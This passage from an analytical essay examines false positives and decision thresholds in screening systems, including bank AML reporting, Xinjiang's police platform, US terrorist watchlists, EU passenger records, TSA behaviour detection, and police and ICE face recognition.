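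The rules may be about to change in the direction Takáts wanted. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed to "fundamentally reform" its requirements for anti-money-laundering programmes. In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. The Federal Reserve followed in July with a proposal to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or just weaker.

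Punishing misses less severely would lead banks to raise their threshold, but not to consider the harm false positives cause. Large fines also remain possible. In August, FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services for wilful violations. Customers are poorly placed to object because federal law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a report, although regulators confirmed in September that the bank may discuss a suspicious transaction with the customer.

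### Can a flag be false in Xinjiang?

Everyone agrees on what money laundering is, which makes bank reports an easier case than the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. The platform gathers data on everyone in the region and flags people for investigation. The authorities have sent many of those flagged to camps that, by credible estimates, held up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims.

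For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers obtained the app that officials use with the platform and had a security company reverse-engineer it. The app treats many lawful behaviours as suspicious, including avoiding the front door, using more electricity than normal and having WhatsApp on a phone. It also prompts officers to investigate people whose relatives have a new phone number. The researchers couldn't log in, so they learned what officers had to look for but not how the central system compiled its lists.

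According to leaked police bulletins, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in about a week of June 2017. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that the police criminally detained 706 of them, sent 15,683 to camps, put 2,096 under surveillance and classed 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained". The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which obtained the documents, lists some of the reasons people were not detained: the police could not find them, they had died and someone else was using their identity cards, or they were students or officials who were "difficult to handle".

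These figures leave 419 people, under 2%, whom the police might have cleared. If police decisions count as ground truth, the platform's precision was about 98%. That figure is worthless as a measure of accuracy because the police applied their own loose standard to confirm the platform's suspicions. According to ICIJ, the documents called for arrest in almost any circumstance unless officials could rule out suspicion. This standard is close to the threshold of zero that a deployer would use if its C_FP were zero.

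As with SAVE, whether a flag can be false depends on how the target is defined. If the target is "a person who uses WhatsApp", the platform makes a mistake only when its data are wrong, for instance when someone else has borrowed the phone. If the target is "an untrustworthy person" and the police decide who is untrustworthy, the platform can't make a mistake. But outsiders can also judge flags against the purpose the Chinese government has stated. It told ICIJ's partners that the centres exist for "the prevention of terrorism", so a flag on someone with no link to terrorism is false by the government's own account.

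On that definition, precision looks very low. Another bulletin reported 1,869,100 Uyghur users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, of whom 32 had joined what the authorities considered terrorist organisations. A rule that flagged all these users would flag about 58,000 people for each such member. The Chinese government calls the documents fabricated, although the experts ICIJ consulted judged them authentic. The government also points out that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack. Even if the camps were the reason, that would show only that the screening caught the dangerous people, not how many others it caught.

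The detentions would be just as wrong even if the system made no errors by its own rule and flagged exactly the people who prayed without permission.

It is less clear whether the people running the platform were indifferent to false positives or wanted them. James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese government documents, told ICIJ that the authorities believed they could predict trouble from large amounts of data. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese surveillance, considered the apparent randomness part of the design: "you don't know when you're not OK." Officials also faced quotas of a kind. The app scores them on how well they complete their tasks, and ICIJ cites reports that police in some villages had orders to take nearly 40% of the adults. Once the real targets run out, police can only meet an order like that by taking people who are false positives.

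### The autocrat's calibration dilemma

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that even autocrats can't ignore false positives for long.

1. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. A lower one flags more innocent people, and a higher one misses more opponents.
2. Active opponents are rare, so even a very accurate system flags mostly innocent people.
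3. Better AI can't remove the problem, because people learn to avoid whatever triggers a flag and officials adjust the data to please their superiors.
4. False positives hurt the ruler. They swamp the security services, create grievances and teach people that obedience won't keep them safe.
5. A ruler who sets the threshold low therefore provokes a backlash and has to loosen control, until the next scare leads to another tightening. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash".

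If this is right, the backlash replaces h in the threshold formula. A ruler who doesn't care about the people flagged will still act as if he cared somewhat, because wronging them is dangerous for him.

Their main evidence is China's health codes, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. A red code could confine someone to their home, and the system quarantined people by mistake without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Protests against pandemic controls spread across several cities that November, and on December 7 the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began.

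This shows that arbitrary restrictions can anger enough people to matter, but it is weaker evidence about thresholds. If the reports are correct, officials in Henan used the codes to stop people they had chosen, so those restrictions were not calibration errors. Many protesters were angry about lockdowns, which confined whole neighbourhoods without making predictions about individuals. The government also had economic reasons to give way. It relaxed disease control, but political screening got tighter, since Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the authorities went on to detain or pressure some of the protesters.

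People lived under the controls for nearly three years before the reversal. The controls also affected people all over China, who could recognise a shared grievance, whereas the Xinjiang platform's false positives fell mainly on Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, about 13 million people in a country of 1.4 billion. A ruler who can confine the errors to a small and unpopular minority may face little backlash from everyone else.

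A government can also suppress the backlash. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Iran, where street cameras failed to make women obey the dress code or to prevent the huge protests of January 2026. The government survived by shooting people, and may have killed more than 30,000. This is evidence that the cameras were ineffective, but it also shows that a government can stay in power despite an enormous backlash.

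The claim that false positives overwhelm the security services also needs qualifying. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. More processing power can, however, reduce the work of handling the flags. If software can sort through 10,000 false alarms overnight, the backlog that restrained the police disappears even if precision is still low.

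### If fear is the aim

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that surveillance brings rulers a "dictator's dividend" because people censor themselves when someone might be watching. But they think it also has hidden drawbacks for the ruler. Frightened people pretend to be loyal, so the ruler loses track of what they really think, and their fear can turn to anger once they see the system fail.

Whether false positives weaken deterrence depends on how common they are among people who obey. Suppose ten people in a million are real opponents, and the system flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, but someone who joins the opposition has a 99% chance of being flagged, compared with 1% for someone who stays at home. Obeying is still much safer, so a system with very low precision can deter people very strongly. Obedience protects people much less in a village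 where the police take 40% of the adults, and the argument that indiscriminate repression defeats itself is more convincing there.

This complicates Anastasopoulos and Lian's advice that supporters of democracy publicise the system's failures to weaken its mystique. Reports of opponents it missed show people that they can evade it, but reports of innocent people it flagged may either anger the public or show everyone that they could be next. Anastasopoulos and Lian support their advice with research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people trust an algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes. But people can stop trusting an algorithm's judgement and still fear the police who act on it.

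## Terrorist watchlists and the screening of travellers

The US terrorist watchlist is a database of people the government knows or suspects to be terrorists, and some of their associates. Federal agencies consult it when someone buys a plane ticket, crosses the border or applies for a visa, and local police consult it during traffic stops. Officials put people on the list, and software then checks travellers against it. Either step can produce a false positive, but a matching error is much easier to prove than a wrongful listing.

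Estimates of the list's size differ. *Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction* (Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez, 2023), a critical study for the Brennan Center for Justice, puts it at about 1.2 million people in June 2017, including 4,600 Americans. CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* reported that it had nearly doubled in six years. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* gives a lower figure of just over a million in January 2025, including about 6,000 Americans. That figure comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Some of the difference may come from counting entries instead of people. A leaked No Fly List from 2019 had more than 1.5 million entries, but one person can have several, for aliases and alternative spellings.

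### How a name gets on the list

Any US intelligence or federal law enforcement agency can nominate someone to the terrorist watchlist. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the next steps. Nominations linked to international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the classified evidence, and the FBI handles purely domestic ones. The FBI-run Threat Screening Center then makes the final decision and sends the accepted names to the agencies that screen people.

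The usual standard for listing someone is "reasonable suspicion" that they have engaged in terrorism, are doing so or intend to, or have helped or prepared for it. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez explain that this is a low standard, because a nominator only has to think that someone might meet the criteria, and can nominate them while thinking they probably don't. In terms of the threshold formula, officials may list people whose chance of being a terrorist is well below 50%. If that chance were 20% for everyone on the list, four out of five would be innocent even if every official had followed the rules.

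Different parts of the list have different criteria and consequences.

| Part of the list | Who is on it | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Suspects who also pose a threat of attacking aircraft, the US or its facilities abroad, or of other violent terrorism they are capable of | No flights to, from, within or over the US |
| Selectee and Expanded Selectee Lists | Other suspects, under partly secret criteria | Extra airport screening, sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
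| Other known or suspected terrorists | Suspects who fit none of the lists above | For permanent residents, refusal of citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | Associates of suspects who do not meet the standard themselves | Loss of fast-track airport screening, closer immigration checks |

The Threat Screening Center accepts almost every nomination. Each year, the nominating agencies are supposed to review the Americans they have listed, and the center is supposed to review them twice a year. But GAO's 2025 recommendations suggest that neither safeguard was working reliably. GAO recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center create a process for its annual review, and that the Threat Screening Center monitor whether its own reviews happen on time.

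The pressure on officials is one-sided, as it is for banks that report suspicious transactions. An official who leaves a future attacker off the list can expect an inquiry, but few people will ever hear about a harmless student who is on it. According to Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez, agencies also reward nominations, and a former senior official at the National Counterterrorism Center described a "zero-tolerance approach" in which the list grows because officials fear missing someone. After a man tried to blow up an airliner in 2009 with a bomb in his underwear, the screening center added people in bulk because of their connections to five countries, without the individual suspicion its own rules required.

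### Mistaken identity and wrongful listing

Someone who shares a name and birth date with a suspect can usually prove that they are a different person, because identity has a ground truth that a passport or fingerprint can often establish. The border agency can then record that its officers should not pull them aside again, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, can add them to a "Cleared List".

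Wrongful listing is harder to deal with because the software has found the right person. According to GAO, it can happen when the evidence against someone turns out to be false, when a suspect's record contains an innocent traveller's details, or when someone has cut ties with a suspect but nobody has updated the file. In 2014 a federal judge found that the government had put a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford on the No Fly List by mistake. The error had spread to several databases, and she had lost her visa as a result.

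She could at least point to a mistake, but most listings rest on a judgement about what someone might do, which is hard to refute. If a man spends ten years on the list and never attacks anyone, he may have been harmless all along, the extra screening may have deterred him, or he may still be planning something. His good behaviour therefore can't disprove the suspicion, even though an attack would confirm it.

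Studying many people at once is of limited help. The screening center rejects so few nominees that researchers have little to compare the accepted ones with. Attacks are also too rare for researchers to learn much by following people who have come off the list. If one listed person in 10,000 would commit an attack within a decade, researchers who followed 100 former listees for ten years would expect to see 0.01 attacks, so they would learn almost nothing from finding none.

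An auditor can still check whether the facts in a file are true, and researchers can study whether such facts are more common among terrorists than among other people, the comparison that the likelihood ratio measures. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez cite a former CIA officer who said the government had never tested the indicators that are enough to put someone on the No Fly List.

### What the audits measured

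The best-known audit figures are about record-keeping. In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined 105 watchlist records that had already passed through routine quality review and found that 38% still contained errors or inconsistencies. This figure measures the errors that the review missed, not the share of listed people who were innocent. If the auditors drew the records at random, its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The auditors also found that records from a special clean-up project were generally in good order, so staff could fix the data when they made a concentrated effort.

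Even when the suspicion behind a record is sound, an error such as a wrong birth date can lead officers to stop the wrong traveller and let the suspect through. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General told the Senate that year that the screening center had made progress since a 2005 audit, including a new office for complaints. But the Office said the center's data were still not complete or fully accurate.

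A second audit, in 2009, examined how the FBI added people to the watchlist and removed them. According to Charity & Security Network, the audit found a 35% error rate and that the FBI failed to remove people on time in 72% of cases. The FBI also failed to list some people it was investigating for terrorism. Since the mistakes went in both directions, they look more like poor administration than a policy of listing as many people as possible. But late removals do no obvious harm to the FBI, so it has less reason to fix them than missed listings.

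None of this shows whether the list prevents attacks. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist Nominations and Screening Processes* suggested in 2012 that the government routinely assess whether the list was achieving its intended outcomes. Eleven years later, Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez still called such an assessment overdue. It would need data on police encounters with people on the list, and it is uncertain how consistently state and local police report these. In January 2026 GAO recommended that the FBI find out.

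The oversight board's 2025 report made several recommendations for improving the list's integrity, but the board is now in a poor position to press for them. By April 2026 it had only one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). GAO's 2025 audit led to 24 recommendations. The agencies accepted all of those addressed to them, but five months later they had carried out only one. Five months isn't long for a federal bureaucracy, but several of the recommendations only asked agencies to set deadlines or check whether they were meeting them.

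### Asking to come off

Travellers who think they are on the watchlist can complain to the Department of Homeland Security. Most never learn whether they were right, because the government normally refuses to confirm or deny it. Officials argue that a suspect who knew he was listed could destroy evidence or change his behaviour. Americans on the No Fly List can ask for confirmation and reasons, but the reasons may contain little detail. The only reason one man received was that he had travelled to a particular country in a particular year.

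Americans filed about 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO found that 289 of them, or 1.5%, concerned the terrorist watchlist. Many of the others came from people whom airport staff had picked at random for extra screening. In 21 of the 289 cases, the government had confused the person with somebody on the list. It removed 88 people from the list, moved nine to a less restrictive part of it, and left 171 where they were.

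Officials removed 88 of the 268 complainants who were on the list, or about a third. This does not show that a third of all 6,000 listed Americans should come off, because people with a strong case are probably more likely to complain. Some of the 88 may also have belonged on the list when officials first put them there. The figures leave out foreigners, who make up more than 99% of the list.

The removals are more informative about the routine reviews, many of which I guess were late or superficial. If the screening center reviewed every listed American twice a year, each of the 88 should have had a recent review or been about to get one. Some may have supplied new information with their complaints, and others' circumstances may have recently changed, but 88 is a lot of people to explain that way.

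The 171 unchanged cases also do not show that those people belonged on the list. The officials who reviewed them applied the same standard of reasonable suspicion, so the outcome means the suspicion remained, whether or not it was correct. The No Fly List figures are too small to help. Nine people asked for more information about their status. By the end of the period, one had moved to a less restrictive list and eight were still waiting.

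### Passenger records in Europe

The European Union screens travellers who are not on any watchlist. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send governments a passenger name record (PNR) for everyone who flies into or out of the EU, including their name, payment details and travel documents. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues, 2025) describes how national police units can match these records against databases of wanted people or apply rules meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. The rules are secret, but typical examples of suspicious behaviour are paying in cash, booking at the last minute and taking an oddly long route. In 2008, the National Research Council doubted that this kind of pattern-based search could identify terrorists.

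An official must check each flag before passing it on to the police, customs or border guards. In Austria, this check removed most of the flags. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, cites an official answer covering the system's first few months in 2019. The authorities received 7,633,867 records, and the software produced about 490 flags a day. Officials confirmed 51 matches, and airport staff intervened in 30 cases.

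The answer gives no total for the flags, but 490 a day adds up to 37,000 to 50,000, depending on whether the count began in February or March. About one flag in 700 to 1,000 therefore remained after the check. The software flagged roughly 0.5% to 0.7% of records, several times the 0.1% that critics assume when they estimate that the system produces 500,000 false positives a year across the EU.

epicenter.works emphasises the harm to thousands of wrongly flagged passengers, who can face investigations or miss their trips. The figures give only limited support for this, because 30 interventions means that most flagged passengers probably noticed nothing. They did lose some privacy when an official looked into them. And a "confirmed" match, like a "confirmed true alert" at the London stations, may show only that the passenger was the person in the database.

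The Court of Justice of the EU upheld the system in 2022 but limited it. Governments may screen all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise they may screen only particular routes or airports, and must have grounds for choosing them. The court generally ruled out self-learning software that changes the screening rules without human involvement. Officials may pass on a flag only if they have a reasonable suspicion, and a passenger who faces further examination must be able to understand the rules well enough to decide whether to go to court.

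Wernick and colleagues object that the court never dealt with base rates. The court relied on human checks to remove false positives, without defining a true positive. The directive says the rules should keep the number of wrongly identified people to a minimum, but governments don't have to report their error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether a government is trying to do this.

### How many false alarms travellers accept

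Passengers might not mind false alarms. In April 2023 Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland, asking half about air travel and half about ferries. Each respondent read about 200 passengers, some of whom a computer had flagged. Police had then examined the flagged passengers' personal information and found zero to four criminals and one to 30 innocent people. Respondents chose whether to prioritise catching criminals, even if it meant more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if it meant fewer alerts.

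The researchers turned each answer into a range for the number of false alarms that person would accept. Someone who saw ten false alarms and chose security would accept between ten and 200, while someone who chose privacy would accept fewer than ten. Combining the ranges in a statistical model gave an average of about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers (12.9%) and 22 per 200 ferry passengers (11.1%). Women accepted about 29% more false alarms than men.

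These rates are surprisingly high. The researchers estimate that applying the air travel figure to flights into and out of the EU would mean about 140,000 manual checks a day. Finns have unusually high trust in their police, and only 2% of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. Many respondents may have assumed that the false alarms would affect other people.

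The number of criminals caught made no detectable difference to people's answers, which is a further reason to doubt that they were weighing costs against benefits. Someone making that trade-off should accept more false alarms for four criminals than for none. The question also asked about general priorities, so people may just have been saying that they cared about security. The harm in the story was a police check of personal information, which under the survey's assumptions would always clear the innocent. We can't infer from the results how many wrongful flight bans Finns would accept.

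### Reading faces at the checkpoint

The TSA tried a method that needed no records. Under SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), officers watched people in airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, and pulled aside those who showed enough signs. The agency expanded the programme across the country before establishing that it worked.

GAO reviewed the programme's results in 2010. Over about four years, officers had referred about 152,000 passengers for extra screening, and police had arrested about 1,100 of them, or 0.7%. Common reasons for arrest were immigration offences, outstanding warrants and false documents. TSA officials did not know whether the programme had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. GAO also found that at least 16 people whom the authorities later linked to terrorist plots had passed through airports where the programme was operating.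 Nobody knew whether these people had shown any of the signs or whether officers had been watching, so this is weak evidence against the programme.

In 2013 GAO examined the evidence behind SPOT. Reviews covering more than 400 studies had found that people detect deception from behaviour about as well as chance, or slightly better. A study for Homeland Security had found SPOT better than random selection at picking out passengers with problems such as false documents, but GAO judged its data and methods too weak to establish that the programme worked. Referral rates also varied widely between officers, which suggests that a passenger's chance of being flagged depended partly on who was on duty. GAO recommended limiting funding for the programme, which had by then cost about $900 million.

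Homeland Security disagreed, and the TSA continued the programme with a revised list of signs. In 2017 GAO checked the 178 sources the agency cited to support the list and found that 175 offered no valid evidence. By then the TSA had abolished the separate job of behaviour detection officer, but ordinary screening staff could still use the method. The TSA had taken seven years to cut the programme back this far in response to bad results.

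### From a bag search to a flying ban

The agencies' best argument is that a missed attacker can kill hundreds of people, while extra screening delays an innocent traveller by a few minutes. Suppose an attack does $1 billion of harm and a bag search does $20 of harm to the passenger in lost time and embarrassment. If the search would reliably stop the attack, it is worth doing whenever the chance that the passenger is about to carry one out exceeds one in 50 million. The searches could therefore be justified even though almost all the flags would be false.

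A ban on flying does much more harm. If years without flying do $100,000 of harm to someone who loses work and can't visit relatives, the ban is justified only when the chance that he would attempt an attack is at least one in 10,000. That is the threshold if the alternative is doing nothing, but the government could instead search him thoroughly before every flight. If the search would stop 99% of attacks, the ban only adds protection against the remaining 1%, and the required chance rises to about one in 100. Without tests of the indicators, the government can't show that people on the No Fly List pose that much risk.

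Deterrence is a reasonable argument for screening, and a lack of arrests doesn't refute it. SPOT may have kept terrorists away from airports, but random searches could also deter them without requiring officers to read faces. Secrecy weakens a watchlist as a deterrent because people who don't know they are listed can't respond to it. A group that fears the list may also recruit someone who isn't on it.

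The claim that the burden is small weakens as more organisations use the same watchlist entry. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez describe Ashraf Maniar, an American whom the government kept off planes for years because of a friendship and his humanitarian work in Syria. He got off the No Fly List but apparently stayed on the wider watchlist, and Pakistani intelligence officers detained him for four days when he visited his family. Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran with no criminal record, sued the Oklahoma City police after officers repeatedly pulled him over, handcuffed him twice and arrested him at gunpoint. One of the officers had received an automatic alert linking Long's licence plate to the watchlist. The department has since told its officers not to stop drivers solely because they are on the watchlist.

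## Face recognition under different deployers

Officials can rarely check whether their suspicion of a traveller was right, but a face match either identifies the right person or it doesn't. Face recognition is therefore useful for seeing how much error comes from the software and how much from the organisation that runs it. Police used software from NEC both at a football final in Cardiff in 2017, where 93% of the flags were false, and on the streets of London in 2026, where about 0.5% were false.

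### Searching a gallery

The gallery is the set of stored pictures that the software searches. It may be small, like a watchlist, or enormous, like a government's store of immigration photographs. A one-to-many search scores the new face against every picture in the gallery.

Depending on its settings, the software may report every picture that scores above the threshold, or only the best one. It may also return the closest few faces with no threshold, in which case the search always produces somebody, even if the person being searched for isn't in the gallery.

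Suppose that pictures of two different people have a probability m of scoring above the threshold, and that the gallery contains N pictures of other people. Then

expected false matches per search = N × m

and the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − m)^N, if the comparisons are independent. For a realistic m, the Federation of American Scientists reports that the best algorithm in NIST's tests in early 2025 produced a false match in 0.3% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots. That works out at about 1.9 false matches per billion comparisons.

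| Gallery size | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.00003 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 1.6 million | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 12 million | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1.2 billion | 2.25 | 89% |

The algorithm and the threshold are the same in every row. To get the chance of a false match in the largest gallery back to 0.3%, the deployer would have to raise the threshold until false matches were about 750 times rarer per comparison. The system would then miss more of the people it should find.

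Real systems do better than the bottom row suggests, because they can narrow the search (by age or sex, for example) and return only a few candidates. If the person is in the gallery, their own picture will usually score higher than strangers' pictures, so reporting only the best match removes most of the errors. This doesn't help someone who isn't in the gallery, since their best match is always a stranger. The table is also only a rough guide because m isn't constant, as the software scores people of the same sex, age and ancestry as more similar.

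### What the NIST tests measure

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines the false positive rate of a search as depending on the gallery size and the threshold. In the mugshot test described above, NIST sets the threshold to produce a chosen false positive rate, then compares the algorithms by how few people they miss. At 0.3% false positives, the best one missed about one match in 2,000. The false positive rate is therefore a condition of the test, and a deployer that buys the best algorithm and lowers the threshold will get more false positives than NIST did.

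Vendors are still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned vendor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's mugshot tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, which is a hundredth the size of a gallery of 1.2 billion. It also said it had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Singal (2026) reports in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the one-to-many rankings a month later.

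Most pictures in these tests are much better than a street camera's. When the best mugshot algorithm matched pictures from a self-service kiosk to visa photographs, it missed about one person in 30, roughly 18 times its miss rate on mugshots. The Federation of American Scientists considers even the kiosk pictures close to ideal compared with surveillance footage.

Poor-quality images mainly cause misses, because a blurred face doesn't closely match any photo, even one of the same person. They cause false positives when the deployer lowers the match threshold to recover the misses, or accepts the closest match, however weak. Laboratory testers can't predict which of these a police force will do.

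The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) once ran pictures of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, which matched 28 of them to other people's mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%, when the documentation recommended 99% for police work. That is a fair defence of the algorithm but a poor one of the product, because a careless police force would probably have kept the default too.

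### From Cardiff to Oxford Circus

South Wales Police scanned the crowds at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff and compared them with a database of custody pictures. Meyer (2018), in *Police Tested Facial Recognition at a Major Sporting Event*, reports that the software produced 2,470 flags, of which 173 were correct. About 93% were therefore false, though press reports gave the figure as 92%. The force did better at an Elvis festival, with ten correct flags and seven false ones, and worse at a rock concert, where all five flags were false. Officers arrested nobody because of a false flag, although they questioned some people. The force blamed poor pictures and an NEC algorithm that the company had since replaced.

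London's Metropolitan Police had similar trouble at first. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, its system scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight flags, seven of them false. Big Brother Watch objects that the force preferred to report errors as a share of faces scanned, which here gives 0.08%, rather than as a share of flags, which gives 88%.

The Metropolitan Police returned to Oxford Circus with live facial recognition three times between February and July 2026. Its deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists about 131,000 faces scanned on those three days and 28 flags, none of them known to be false.

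| Deployment | Flags | Known false | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff final, 2017 | 2,470 | 2,297 | 93% |
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Met, 6 January to 7 September 2026 | 2,435 | 13 | 0.5% |

In the year ending in September 2025, the last full year for which the Met has reported totals, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives the number of flags. The 2026 log adds up to about 4.1 million faces and 1,270 arrests in eight months.

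The recent London deployments used a newer algorithm and better watchlist pictures than were used in Cardiff. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that the Met compiles its list mainly from custody photographs, because stills from security cameras aren't accurate enough. The Met also used a threshold of 0.64 at every deployment in the log.

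Changing only the threshold changes the number of false positives. The National Physical Laboratory tested one NEC algorithm at several settings, and Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that the laboratory found no false positives at 0.64 and expected about one per 6,000 faces at 0.6. At 0.58 and 0.56 there were more, and they affected Black people more often. For scale, BBC News' *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says* describes a demonstration in which the cameras correctly identified a reporter with a score of 0.7.

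The Met also recorded far fewer false flags than the gallery arithmetic predicts. At 1.9 false matches per billion comparisons, searching a list of about 17,700 people for each of 4.1 million faces should have produced around 135 false flags, but the log has 13. The most likely reason is that 0.64 is a stricter threshold than the one NIST used, though the number of faces is only the force's estimate. Correct flags were also rare, at about one per 1,700 faces, but precision was above 99% because false flags were far rarer, at about one per 310,000.

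The log relies on the force's own judgements, and about 40 of the flags counted as true are marked "unconfirmed". Even if all of those were wrong, precision would be about 98%.

### Correct flags that lead nowhere

About 36% of the flags in the 2026 log ended in no action. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) counts 925 people whom officers stopped in 2025 but took no further action against, compared with 1,130 arrests. Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the cameras, but the force's own figures show a similar pattern.

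Part of the explanation is that the watchlist includes people who are obeying a court order, and officers stop them to check that they are. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 flags were correct by the Met's definition, and the checks may have been reasonable, but precision doesn't measure whether they were worth making.

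Garbett also objects that the watchlist keeps growing, and suspects that the Met adds names to a standing list instead of choosing people likely to be in the area. The 2026 lists mostly held between 17,000 and 19,000 people. If Garbett is right, the extra names produce more false flags even when the algorithm is excellent, because doubling the list roughly doubles the expected number.

### Who gets the false flags

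Eight of the ten people the Met wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the Met's response that the sample is very small and the imbalance is "not statistically significant". Big Brother Watch called the imbalance disturbing.

Ten false flags is a small sample, but large enough to reveal a very large difference. Suppose 40% of the people who passed the cameras were Black, well above their share of London's population. If false flags fell on people at random, eight or more of the ten would fall on Black people only about 1% of the time. The Met may have used a different comparison, such as one that allows for who is on the watchlist, but when compared with the people passing the cameras, the imbalance is hard to explain by chance.

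That doesn't establish the cause, which could be the algorithm or the watchlist. Each would need a different remedy. The algorithm may be worse at telling Black faces apart. Among the ten best algorithms in NIST's one-to-one tests in March 2025, the false positive rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, though the chief scientist of a leading vendor told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups in practice is more like 1.5 times. If the watchlist contains a disproportionate number of Black people, a Black passer-by has more chances to resemble someone on it, even with an algorithm that works equally well for every group.

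The harm to these ten people was fairly small. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. It was worse for Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that tries to keep young people away from knife crime. The cameras wrongly flagged him near London Bridge in February 2024, and Garbett reports that officers held him for 30 minutes and released him only after he showed them a picture of his passport. Thompson and Big Brother Watch took the Metropolitan Police to court. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that it won and that there were 12 false flags the previous year.

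### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, uses face recognition very differently. Its agents photograph people with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed. The app searches government databases for each face and returns a name and immigration information.

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, wrote a privacy analysis of the app in May 2025, and the press first reported on the app that June. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) describes the rules in a letter to the department, co-signed by 24 other organisations. People can't refuse a scan, and the department can keep their photographs for 15 years, even if they are citizens. The department decided that existing privacy documents covered the app, but one of them dealt with people already under investigation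 or facing removal, while agents can scan anyone they meet.

By February 2026 agents were using the app across the country, on protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that the app drew on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, about 70,000 times the size of the Met's watchlist. Many of those images must be repeat pictures of the same people, however, and a single search may not cover them all.

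In 2025, agents in Oregon used ICE's facial recognition app to scan a woman they had detained during an immigration raid. The app returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* takes this account from a CBP official's testimony.

Someone who isn't in the databases would get roughly this result, given the gallery's size. At the rate assumed earlier, she would match about two strangers in 1.2 billion pictures, and a slight change of angle between photographs could change which one ranked first. This explanation is only a guess, because she may have been in the databases and the photographs may have been bad. If a fifth of the people agents scan had no picture on file, and the app searched all the pictures at that threshold, about 18% of all scans would return a stranger's name. A stricter threshold or a narrower search would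 make this share much lower.

Scanning someone twice is an easy check. If the scans return different names, at least one is wrong. Getting the same name twice is less conclusive, because the same lookalike can rank first both times. A similarity score would also help, because without one an agent can't tell a near-certain match from a face that barely passed the threshold.

### When the match outranks the birth certificate

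ICE told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. A face match isn't conclusive, though agents have good reason to be careful with birth certificates. A birth certificate has no photograph, so someone could be carrying another person's, whereas a good face match connects the record to the person standing there.

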